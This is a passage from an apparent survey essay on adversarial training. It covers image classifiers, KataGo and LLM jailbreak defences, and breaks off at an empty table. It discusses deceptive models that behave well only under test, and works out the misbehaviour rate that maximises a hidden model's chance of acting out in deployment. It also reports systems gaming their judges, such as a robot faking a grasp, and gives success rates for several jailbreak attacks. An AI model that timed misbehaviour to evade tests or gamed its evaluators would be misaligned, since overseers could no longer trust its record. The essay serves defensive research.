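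Both versions assume that the model can tell tests from real use and that training corrects only observed misbehaviour. If so, each correction may teach the model to be more careful about when it misbehaves. This argument is about the model's own conduct, but the same process could produce a chatbot that refuses the jailbreaks its developers use and complies with others.

A supporter of adversarial training can answer that honesty may be easier to learn. An agent that steals only from real accounts needs a rule for telling them apart from test accounts, which an honest agent does not need. If training favours simpler solutions, correcting a theft might remove the tendency to steal. This hope is reasonable, but a clean test record cannot confirm it, because an agent that steals only from real accounts would have one too. Sleeper Agents, the best-known experiment on the question, used backdoors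 that researchers had planted.

Better tests offer a more practical answer. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* works out what a hostile model could do if it had no means of telling training from use. It could only misbehave at random and hope that the occasion was real. Suppose there are $n$ occasions in training and $m$ in use, and developers discard any model that misbehaves even once in training. A model that misbehaves with probability $q$ on each occasion gets what it wants with probability

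$$(1-q)^{n}\,\big[1-(1-q)^{m}\big].$$

The best choice of $q$ for the model makes $(1-q)^m$ equal to $n/(m+n)$. If the model gets through training, it will misbehave at least once in use with probability $m/(m+n)$. With a million training occasions and 10,000 real ones, this probability is about 1%. With 100 million real ones, it is about 99%.

Realistic tests should therefore work best for opportunities that rarely occur in use, such as a chance to switch off a company's monitoring system, because developers can stage those far more often than they arise. But this calculation requires that the model find no difference between staged and real opportunities, and Hubinger doubts that developers could achieve this against a model actively looking for one. *Latent Adversarial Training* suggests that developers trick a deceptive model into believing it is already deployed, which also requires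 a convincing imitation of real use.

Hubinger also describes a model that isn't deceptive during training but would become deceptive later, once it had more time to think or learned more about its situation. An inspector would find no deception during training, so the overseer would have to predict how the model's reasoning might develop as well as check what it does now.

None of this proves that adversarial training must teach concealment. How often it does so is a question for experiments.

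### Learning to exploit the judge

The arguments so far assume that the judge correctly marks any bad behaviour it sees. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) questions this. Developers cannot have people grade every output, so they often use a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings to predict how a person would rate an output. FAR.AI calls such models helper models and thinks that, like other machine learning systems, they will have weaknesses that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit. Training pushes the main system towards whatever the helper scores highly, so it will tend to find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons, much as an attack search finds inputs that fool a classifier.

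The main system can come to exploit the reward model's errors without having any aim of its own, because training already selects for high scores. FAR.AI notes that reward models for language give high scores to some kinds of gibberish. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the main system close to its earlier behaviour, where the reward model is more reliable. People who judge a system's behaviour can make the same sort of mistake as a reward model. In one case, a robot in training learned to appear to grasp an object when it wasn't doing so.

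Adversarial training can go wrong in the same way. FAR.AI cites a 2017 study in which training image classifiers on slightly altered images led to gradient masking, where the usual attacks find no useful direction in which to change the image but attacks prepared on another model still work. The classifiers had become better at defeating the attack used in training without becoming much more robust. If a language model's judge also has blind spots, developers may see the measured attack success rate fall while the real one stays high. They could train the judge adversarially too, but they would need something else to check its judgments.

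The severity of the problem depends on how developers use the helper. FAR.AI rates the risk as high when a learned model rewards the main system, and as low to medium when the main system only imitates human examples. A helper used only for testing also gets a low to medium rating, because the main system isn't rewarded for fooling it. But a company that has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to abandon it after one failed test. It will probably adjust the training and test again, and after enough attempts the test becomes part of the training.

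The strongest reply is that the reward model need not stay fixed. As training proceeds, people can rate the main system's new outputs, including any that exploit the reward model, and developers can use those ratings to update the reward model. It then only has to be right about outputs close to those the main system currently produces, and only until people have rated the next set. On this view, training with a weak reward model needs more human ratings but doesn't fail as a result.

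FAR.AI accepts that updating the reward model helps, but worries that the main system may find new exploits faster than people can correct them, and that people won't correct an exploit that fools them too. The disagreement is partly about how much the reward model learns from each correction. People may keep up if correcting one exploit teaches it to reject a thousand similar ones, but if they have to correct each exploit separately, they could need more ratings than they can afford. The calculator example raised the same question of whether training teaches a general rule or only the cases it contains.

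FAR.AI also proposes that developers periodically return the main system to an earlier saved version and retrain it with the updated reward model. This would make the reward model's task easier, because an exploit could work once as long as the same one didn't keep working. If the retrained system turned out very differently from the original, that would suggest the original had been exploiting the reward model.

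The argument is that robustness is difficult to achieve, and FAR.AI has estimated the odds of achieving it. It counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller failures remain. In 2023 it gave a 20% chance that the problem would be solved before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. It gave a 45% chance that the problem would be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. These subjective estimates imply a 65% chance of eventual success. FAR.AI is more worried about the period before a solution, when developers would have to align powerful systems using helper systems that the powerful ones can exploit.

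FAR.AI would rather design safety methods that work even with exploitable helpers than count on fixing the helpers in time. One of its recommendations is to keep test results out of training wherever developers don't need them there. Adversarial training deliberately trains on them. A company could compromise by training on some of its attacks and reserving others, along with a separate judge, for testing only. It would fix fewer of its known failures but have better reason to trust the final test.

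## What adversarial training achieved in image recognition and Go

Researchers have tested adversarial training longest on image classifiers, and more recently on programs that play Go. In both cases the threat model is exact and, unlike with harmful text, it is clear whether an attack worked, because a label is either right or wrong and a game has a winner. If adversarial training were nearly adequate anywhere, these would be good places to see it.

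### Training on the worst small change

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, each showing one of ten things, such as a horse, a frog or a truck. A photograph is a list of brightness values between 0 and 255. In the usual threat model the attacker knows everything about the classifier and may change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Researchers write this limit as 8/255.

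Mądry and colleagues attacked each training picture by repeating one update:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack moves each brightness value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction given by the gradient $\nabla_x L$, and $\Pi$ then returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. For example, if a value is 100 in the original photograph, the attacker may set it anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts from a random point in that range, such as 105. If the gradient points towards a brighter value, a step of 2 takes it to 107. A second step would take it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. Every other value in the picture is changing too, and the gradient may later reverse and lower this one again.

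Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps before training on each picture, and computed a new attack each time the picture was reused. Training this way ignores that changing the network would also change the attack. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies this shortcut when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for their networks, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily.

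Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step version of the attack, a result they called "still far from satisfactory". Their optimism came more from handwritten digits, where a network kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest attack.

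The quality of the search made a large difference. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues adapted to that method's narrow range of changes and showed no resistance to the multi-step attack. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave every picture the same label. Supporters of adversarial training expect failures like these, since a better search fixed the first and a bigger network fixed the second.

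### The record since 2017

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The top CIFAR-10 entry for changes of up to 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The model classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. It was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* listed the rankings in June 2026.

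The second entry adds an operation to the same network, which raised its accuracy against AutoAttack to 75.28%. A gradient attack adapted to that operation reduced the accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without the operation. So the best accuracy under attack rose from about 46% in 2017 to about 74% in 2024, and did not change in the next two years. The real gain is probably slightly larger than the difference between those figures, because AutoAttack is a harder test than the one Mądry and colleagues used.

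*VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust classifiers with conventionally trained ones of the same or similar architecture and found that the robust ones were generally still substantially less accurate on ordinary pictures. The robust CIFAR-10 models in its 8/255 comparison classified between 82% and 94% of unaltered pictures correctly, whereas the best conventional classifiers are close to 100%. But in a CIFAR-10 comparison that used a different measure of the size of a change, some robust models matched or beat the conventional reference.

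### How high the score can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know why such a small problem remained unsolved after so much work. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on millions of synthetic pictures from image generators of varying quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used in training. With perfect synthetic pictures it reduces to

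$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs ($\alpha$ is no longer the step size). A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but neither reduces $E$. Lower-quality synthetic pictures raise $E$ and make additional data less useful.

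The law correctly implied that the previous record-holder's network was too large for its compute. A network a third of that size scored about one percentage point higher with the same compute. The new record required both better settings and more compute, using 300 million synthetic pictures and over 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations.

At larger scales, however, robust accuracy is predicted to level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic data. Getting close to that level would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues estimate would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. That is up to a billion times the compute of their largest run, and a formula fitted to runs of modest size may not hold at that scale. The formula also describes only one family of networks trained in one way. A better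 training method would follow a different curve, and they recommend looking for one instead of just using more compute.

They then checked whether people could do better than 90%. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the record network, and on average got about 64% right. If people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the limit that the scaling law predicts.

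Many of the pictures no longer matched their labels. In one, the attack had altered a horse until people no longer saw one. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 pictures as invalid, using the answers of the three people and of GPT-4, a language model that can read images. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. The threat model assumes that a change of 8/255 leaves the right answer unchanged, but that assumption seems to be false for about 7% of the whole test set.

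A score of 100% is therefore the wrong target, but the invalid pictures explain only a small part of the shortfall. Removing them raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap between the two is about 17 percentage points with or without those pictures.

The human figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a small and unusual sample of three people on the research team, and nobody tested them on the pictures that the network had labelled correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues also note that the attacks targeted the network, so the result does not measure how well people would handle attacks designed to fool them. The close match between the scaling law and the human study may be partly luck. Earlier research that the team cites found that attacks on robust networks fool people more readily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid pictures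 probably depends on which network is attacked.

### Where the remaining failures come from

Hu and colleagues' split between search and coverage, made for language models, also works well here. The search part looks small. Bartoldson and colleagues say that a 40-step gradient attack typically leaves a network only about one point more accurate than AutoAttack does. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested BETA, a separately designed attack, and found that it matched AutoAttack. When different searches keep finding about the same number of failures, a much stronger search is less likely to exist, though no experiment can exclude it. This supports Mądry and colleagues' 2017 conjecture about gradient attacks.

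Coverage is a bigger problem. Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust on pictures it hasn't seen, an effect that Rice and colleagues described in 2020 and researchers now call robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows it in a network trained against a 10-step attack and tested against a 20-step one. Robust accuracy on new pictures peaked just after the first planned cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, and then fell significantly as training went on. Developers can stop training at the peak or supply far more pictures, as Bartoldson and colleagues did. The need for more pictures agrees with a theorem that robust learning can require more data than ordinary learning.

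A network's robustness also depends on the kind of change used in its training. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values. Suppose one attacker shifts all of them by 8, and another turns a single black pixel white, which shifts three values by 255 each. Measured by the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, the two changes are almost equal in size. Yet training under the 8/255 limit includes only the first. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh reported that robustness to one kind of change transfers poorly to others.

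*Auto-ART* (2026) provides more recent but weaker evidence of the same pattern. It reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten adversarially trained classifiers, which did not include the leading model of 2024. The gap is the robustness lost when a classifier is judged by its worst result across several measures of change. Robustness also depends on the size of the change. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier did well up to the limit used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

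A robust accuracy of 74% therefore measures accuracy only against attackers who follow a rule that real attackers have no reason to follow. Someone who wants a classifier to misread a stop sign can use paint or a sticker.

### Why its rivals fared worse

Over the same years researchers proposed many other defences, and adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, broke most of them. Athalye and colleagues examined a group of published defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen in 2020. The common flaw was gradient masking, which hid the damaging changes from attackers without removing them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* therefore describes testing with non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of very little use on its own.

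The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) looked like an exception. It makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions, feeds them to one network, and takes predictions from several of the network's layers as well as the last. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions so that one very confident layer cannot decide the answer alone. The basic version needed no adversarial training, and its reported robust accuracy was close to the best available. Another promising result was that attacks on it produced changes people could interpret, such as cat-like shapes when the target label was "cat", as attacks on truly robust networks often do.

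In an independent test, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first reproduced a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack. They then lowered it in stages:

- A plain gradient attack with 500 steps brought it to 54.0%.
- Preparing the attack on a copy that used a simple average in place of CrossMax, then applying it to the real defence, brought it to 32.6%.
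- Averaging the gradient over many runs, to cancel the defence's random noise, brought it to 27.5%.
- More steps, more averaging and a different loss brought it to 11.3%.

The best combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred labels, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.6%. The second stage is the most informative because it shows that CrossMax had been concealing a way to attack the model. All these techniques were already known, and Zhang and colleagues think that breaking a new defence now mostly requires thoroughness.

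Zhang and colleagues' first attempt had a serious bug. Each stage of the attack measured its changes from the output of the previous stage, so the total could greatly exceed the limit. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) said that the changes were up to 20 times the permitted size and that the defence kept some real robustness against attacks that obeyed the limit. Zhang and colleagues corrected their results, and the figures above include the correction. They are consistent with Fort's statement about robustness, although 11% is far below 62%. The test used 100 pictures from each set and left out the versions that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had combined with adversarial training, because those models were not public.

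According to Zhang and colleagues, every empirical defence other than adversarial training has eventually been broken. Two other approaches have also lasted, but they work differently, by proving that a classifier is robust or by averaging its answers over many noisy copies of the input. Adversarially trained networks lose a few points when somebody finds a better attack, whereas the multi-scale defence lost about fifty. This is probably because adversarial training uses the same kind of search as a serious attacker, which makes it harder for a network to succeed in training by hiding the gradient. The gradient masking in section 3's 2017 example came from training on weaker attacks.

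### KataGo and the ring of stones

Go is in some ways easier to defend than image recognition. Players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and each other's stones, and an attacker can make only legal moves. The best Go programs play far better than any person, and they learn by playing against themselves. This already resembles adversarial training, because every game includes an opponent looking for mistakes.

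In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program only to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its parameters. Their first version learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next thousand games.

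When they repeated the search against the patched program, they found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo set to 4,096 "visits", the number of steps it takes to explore possible continuations before each move. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. It otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

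A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the attacker's games and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. The attack also worked, less often, against two other superhuman programs that the attacker had never played. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had found the weakness in years of heavy use. Self-play had produced an excellent player without exposing it to a kind of position that a novice could learn to handle.

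### Three attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the repaired program, the attacker won 47% of games, using a slightly different ring.

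In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two defences of their own. One alternated between training the attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The other defence replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives their main results alongside those of Wang and colleagues. Compute figures show the attacker's total as a share of the defender's.

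| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
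| More positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Wang and colleagues put the first attacker's compute at 14% of KataGo's. The table lists 10% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

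The new "gift" attack sets up the board so that KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and the rules then forbid the recapture KataGo needs. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and from the newest ring attack to KataGo's training. Three months later, another ring attacker beat the updated version more often than its predecessor had beaten the December version, despite using less compute. The attackers were different programs, so the rise in win rates from 47% to 65% to 75% isn't a clean trend, but it is certainly not the decline that a supporter of adversarial training would hope to see as training continued. In defence of adversarial training, well under 1% of KataGo's games addressed the problem.

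The nine-round defence tested the method more fully. By the end of each round, the defender was winning more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just trained on, and the final version could beat all the earlier attackers. The next attacker still found a ring that the final version handled badly. To a person, the rings differ only trivially, such as in the size of the attacker's group inside. The right response is always to capture the inner group before losing the ring, and an amateur can do this practically every time. The network apparently learned to deal with particular rings without learning the general rule. The critics' argument from numbers depends on a system handling cases individually like this, which the pocket calculator in section 3 doesn't do.

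The same defender did better against the separately trained attacker, which had no access to the intermediate versions and so better represents an outsider. This attacker won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, which is already enough to make KataGo superhuman. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and its training had stopped making progress. Tseng and colleagues trained a second outside attacker, which also failed at high search. By contrast, the original ring attacker had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at those settings. So nine rounds of adversarial training, with enough search during play, stopped two new attackers trained with moderate compute. The attacker that succeeded had access to the whole series of versions and used about a quarter as much compute as the defender.

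With equal search, this defender lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo from which it had started. Tseng and colleagues had expected no basic conflict in Go between playing well and being robust, and there may be none in principle, but their procedure made KataGo more robust and also a weaker player.

The vision transformer result mainly rules out the explanation, suggested by KataGo's developer, that the weakness came from a network that judges groups of stones locally. A very different network has the same weakness, so the cause is more likely to lie in self-play or in deep learning generally. The attacker's compute figure of 467% is a poor measure of how much compute an attack needs here, because Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer only briefly and the figure includes the attacker's earlier training against KataGo.

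Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the problem can be solved. They found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect against the rest. The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training the defender against them. They propose faster searches, including latent adversarial training, or methods that train against a population of opponents.

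### What the two sides can claim

Supporters can fairly say that adversarial training produces lasting robustness. In image recognition, its results have held up against almost a decade of attacks designed to break them, while most alternatives collapsed. Supporters also seem largely right about the remaining failures, which in both images and Go come mostly from cases the training didn't cover. But they can't infer that a reasonable amount of resources will close the gap. For images, the best available forecast, though uncertain, is that doing so with more of the same training would take an absurd amount. In Go, training on more cases protected mainly against attacks close to the ones already found. Whether language models scale more favourably is a separate question.

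Critics can point out that adversarial training fell short even under easy conditions. The network that leads RobustBench fails on about a quarter of pictures, even though the attacker must obey a strict limit that the developers knew in advance. That is far from the ten nines that Christiano wanted. But failures under fixed budgets don't prove that robustness is impossible, and the best-defended KataGo was much harder for an outsider to attack. People handle the rings without trouble, which also shows that a robust solution exists.

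These experiments can't settle whether training teaches concealment. An image classifier has no plan to hide, and KataGo was playing to win the games it lost. Christiano would have called all of these failures benign. They are evidence about the first of adversarial training's two jobs, resisting outsiders, but not about the accounting agent.

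## Whether trained language models resist attacks they were not trained on

The gradient attacks that work well on images depend on small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter, but an attacker can't change a word by a small amount. In a language model, the gradient shows which way to move the numbers that represent a word, but there may be no real word in that direction, and the nearest one may have a very different effect. An attacker searching over text can therefore use the gradient only as a rough guide, and has to try many real words and run the model on each resulting text to find out which ones help.

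Repeating such a search throughout training takes a lot of computation, which several methods developed since 2024 are meant to reduce. The dispute about adversarial training depends on whether a model trained with a less intensive search also resists attacks that the search does not cover.

### Searching with words

*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark covering 18 attack methods and 33 language models, introduced a training method called R2D2. It runs GCG, the gradient-guided attack described in section 3, inside the training loop. The resulting model resisted GCG better than any earlier defence. But since it was trained against GCG, this result is little evidence that it resists other attacks.

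*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) counts how many times R2D2 runs the model during training. For each harmful request, every training update includes five search steps, and each step runs the model on a batch of candidate prompts. If the batch holds 512 candidates, as in standard GCG, the search takes 5 × 513 = 2,565 runs of the model, compared with two to compute the training losses.

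*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a version of R2D2 on three models with 1.3 to 7.5 billion parameters. The training updates used less than 3% of the arithmetic, and the search used the rest. Developers also have to repeat this computation for every new model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, makes this point about fine-tuning defences in general.

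Developers could save money by searching less for attacks during training, but a weak search can produce a model that resists only the attacks that search finds, as happened with the one-step attack on images in section 4.

### Searching with numbers

A language model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works on. Continuous adversarial training, or CAT, changes these numbers directly and ignores whether the result corresponds to any real word. This brings back the small steps that make image attacks efficient. Let $x$ be the embedded prompt, $\delta$ the attacker's change, $y_h$ a harmful answer and $y_r$ a refusal. In the version that Hu and colleagues describe, the loss is

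$$L_{\text{adv}}=\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta).$$

The search looks for the $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible, and training then adjusts the model to reduce it. Suppose the model gives the harmful answer a probability of one in a million and the refusal one in ten. The loss is then about -11.5. If the search finds a change that makes the two equally likely, the loss rises to 0, and training pushes it back down. A 20-step search needs about 20 forward and 20 backward passes through the model, compared with thousands in R2D2.

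Latent adversarial training searches for attacks deeper in the model, in its internal activations. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into an early part $f$, which turns text into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns activations into an answer. The search changes the activations that $f$ passes to $g$, within a limit on the total size of the change, and training teaches $g$ to answer safely anyway. One such change might stand in for many prompts that have the same effect on the model. Another method, MixAT, combines continuous changes with attacks made of real words.

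Circuit Breakers, an alternative to these methods, trains a model to redirect the internal representations associated with harmful output, so that the model refuses or its answer becomes incoherent. If this worked reliably, developers wouldn't need to find each prompt that leads to harmful output, because the defence would act on the representations that all such prompts produce.

### Five attacks on the same model

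Hu and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and five attacks:

- GCG, using the gradients of the model under attack.
- PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request up to 20 times.
- Best-of-N, which tries 1,000 randomly scrambled copies of the request.
- Direct sampling, which sends the unaltered request 1,000 times.
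- Inpainting, which tries 1,024 prompts written by a diffusion language model, a kind of model that can fill in any missing part of a text.

A judge model scored each answer for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless prompts that the model answered. These prompts come from XSTest and resemble dangerous ones, to test for over-refusal. All figures in the table are percentages.

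| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44 |
| Circuit Breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 46 |
| DAT without the inner search | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 54 |
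| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46 |

The results in the CAT row support the case for adversarial training, because training on one kind of attack protected the model against other kinds. CAT's search never produces a real prompt, yet CAT cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 4% and Best-of-N's from 99% to zero. Protection extended to other kinds of attack much less in image recognition and Go.

The protection did not extend to Inpainting, which still succeeded on 88% of requests. For CAT, latent training and MixAT, the share of requests on which at least one of the five attacks succeeded equals the share for Inpainting alone, so the other four attacks succeeded on no additional requests. Without Inpainting in the evaluation, all three defences would have looked nearly adequate. MixAT, for instance, would have had a failure rate of at most 10%.

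### Past tense, translation and DAT

Hu and colleagues had expected a weakness of this kind, because requests that were translated or rephrased in the past tense had already worked on models that refused elaborate optimised attacks. A translation may share no words with the original request, so a search that makes small changes to the original is unlikely to find it.

Hu and colleagues attribute this to coverage, but their settings suggest that inadequate search also contributed. They set the limit on $\delta$ so high that it had no practical effect. The allowed changes could therefore, in principle, produce any prompt with the same number of tokens, in any language. The worst cases among these prompts would have included many past-tense and translated requests, but twenty gradient steps did not reach them. Starting the search from more varied prompts is one way to compensate.

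For Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set, each paired with the opening of a compliant answer. They gave each opening to LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which wrote 1,000 prompts that might have led to it. They kept the 16 most effective prompts per request, 1,600 in all, and started the continuous search from each of them during training.

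On Llama-3-8B, this method reduced the success rate for any attack to 36%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 18%, compared with 93% for CAT and 75% for MixAT. Both parts of the method were needed. Training the Llama model on LLaDA's prompts without the inner search cut Inpainting's success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of requests.

Further experiments on the Llama model support the emphasis on coverage. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of LLaDA prompts per request from the single most effective one to the 16 most effective, Inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts mattered even more than their number. Against a model trained on the 16 least effective prompts for each request, Inpainting succeeded 61% of the time, more often than against the model trained on the single most effective one.

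It is less clear that DAT resists attacks it wasn't trained on. The requests in the test were new, but Inpainting uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts. On the other four attacks, DAT did no better than its predecessors. Judging by the figures in the table, it would have failed on 8% to 18% of requests without Inpainting, compared with 13% to 17% for CAT and 4% to 10% for MixAT. None of the five attacks used past-tense or translated requests, although failures on those had motivated the method. The experiment shows that training on a broad sample of natural-sounding prompts protects against other prompts from the same source, but this does not close the coverage gap.

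### Why DAT scored both 18% and 44%

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* retested the released DAT models with the same five attacks and the same 100 requests. At least one attack succeeded on 44% of requests to Qwen2.5-14B, more than double the original figure, and on 47% of requests to Llama-3-8B, up from 36%.

On Qwen, PAIR accounts for almost all of the difference between the two tests. Its success rate rose from 0% in the original test to 35% in the retest, while the rates for the other four attacks changed by no more than three percentage points. Together, those four succeeded on at most 19 requests in the retest, so at least 25 of the 44 failures occurred only under PAIR.

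The retest attributes this to a more effective implementation of PAIR but doesn't isolate what made it more effective. Both teams describe 20 attempts per request, so the number of attempts is unlikely to be the reason. The new version was 30 to 47 points stronger against every model both teams tested, including the undefended ones. The original result therefore reflected a weak attack, not a special strength of DAT against PAIR.

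Errors by the judge model could account for some of the rise. In a different test from the same project, the judge gave a score of 0.56 to an article advising gambling addicts never to take payday loans, and so counted it as harmful. But for the other attacks on DAT's Qwen model, the judge gave results similar to the original ones, so judge error is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points.

The higher figure is probably the better estimate, since a low attack success rate can mean either a strong defence or a poor attack. The retest does not overturn the ranking of the methods, though. On Llama-3-8B, latent training failed on 96% of requests and Circuit Breakers on 98%, each about twice DAT's rate.

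### Starting to refuse and continuing to refuse

DAT improves the search for prompts but still teaches the model a fixed response to them. It therefore still has the weakness described in section 1, because training on a standard refusal may teach the model nothing about what to write after "Sure, here is how".

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* proves that two models can have exactly the same training loss but respond in opposite ways to an attack that makes them begin a compliant answer, provided that training never covers what follows that opening. For example, suppose two models each begin a compliant answer once in a thousand attempts, but one always then refuses while the other always continues. They refuse 100% and 99.9% of the time, so an ordinary test can barely distinguish them. If an attacker can force the compliant opening, however, the first model never gives a harmful answer and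 the second always does. The proof treats a model's behaviour at each point in an answer as independent of its behaviour elsewhere. Real networks use the same parameters at every point, so some of the training may carry over to what follows a compliant opening.

The proposed remedy, Adversarial Self-Distillation or ASD, trains the model on its own mistakes. In each round, the developers attack the current model and keep the prompts that worked. The model, called the student, answers these prompts. A frozen copy of the same model, called the teacher, sees only the original request without the attack. At every token of the student's answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next. Where a judge finds the answer harmful, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

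$$D=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token $v$. For example, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that continues the harmful answer and one that turns back. If the student gives 90% to continuing and the teacher gives 10%, $D$ is about 1.76. It falls to zero when they agree.

Let $K$ be the expected sum of $D$ over the rest of the answer. The student's chance of eventually refusing then differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. If $K$ is 0.02 and the teacher refuses 95% of the time, the student refuses at least 85% of the time. If the teacher never refuses, the bound doesn't guarantee that the student ever will. The training procedure only approximates $K$, so the bound explains the method but doesn't guarantee how the trained model will behave.

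The following table gives results from the ASD team's tests, again in percentages.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
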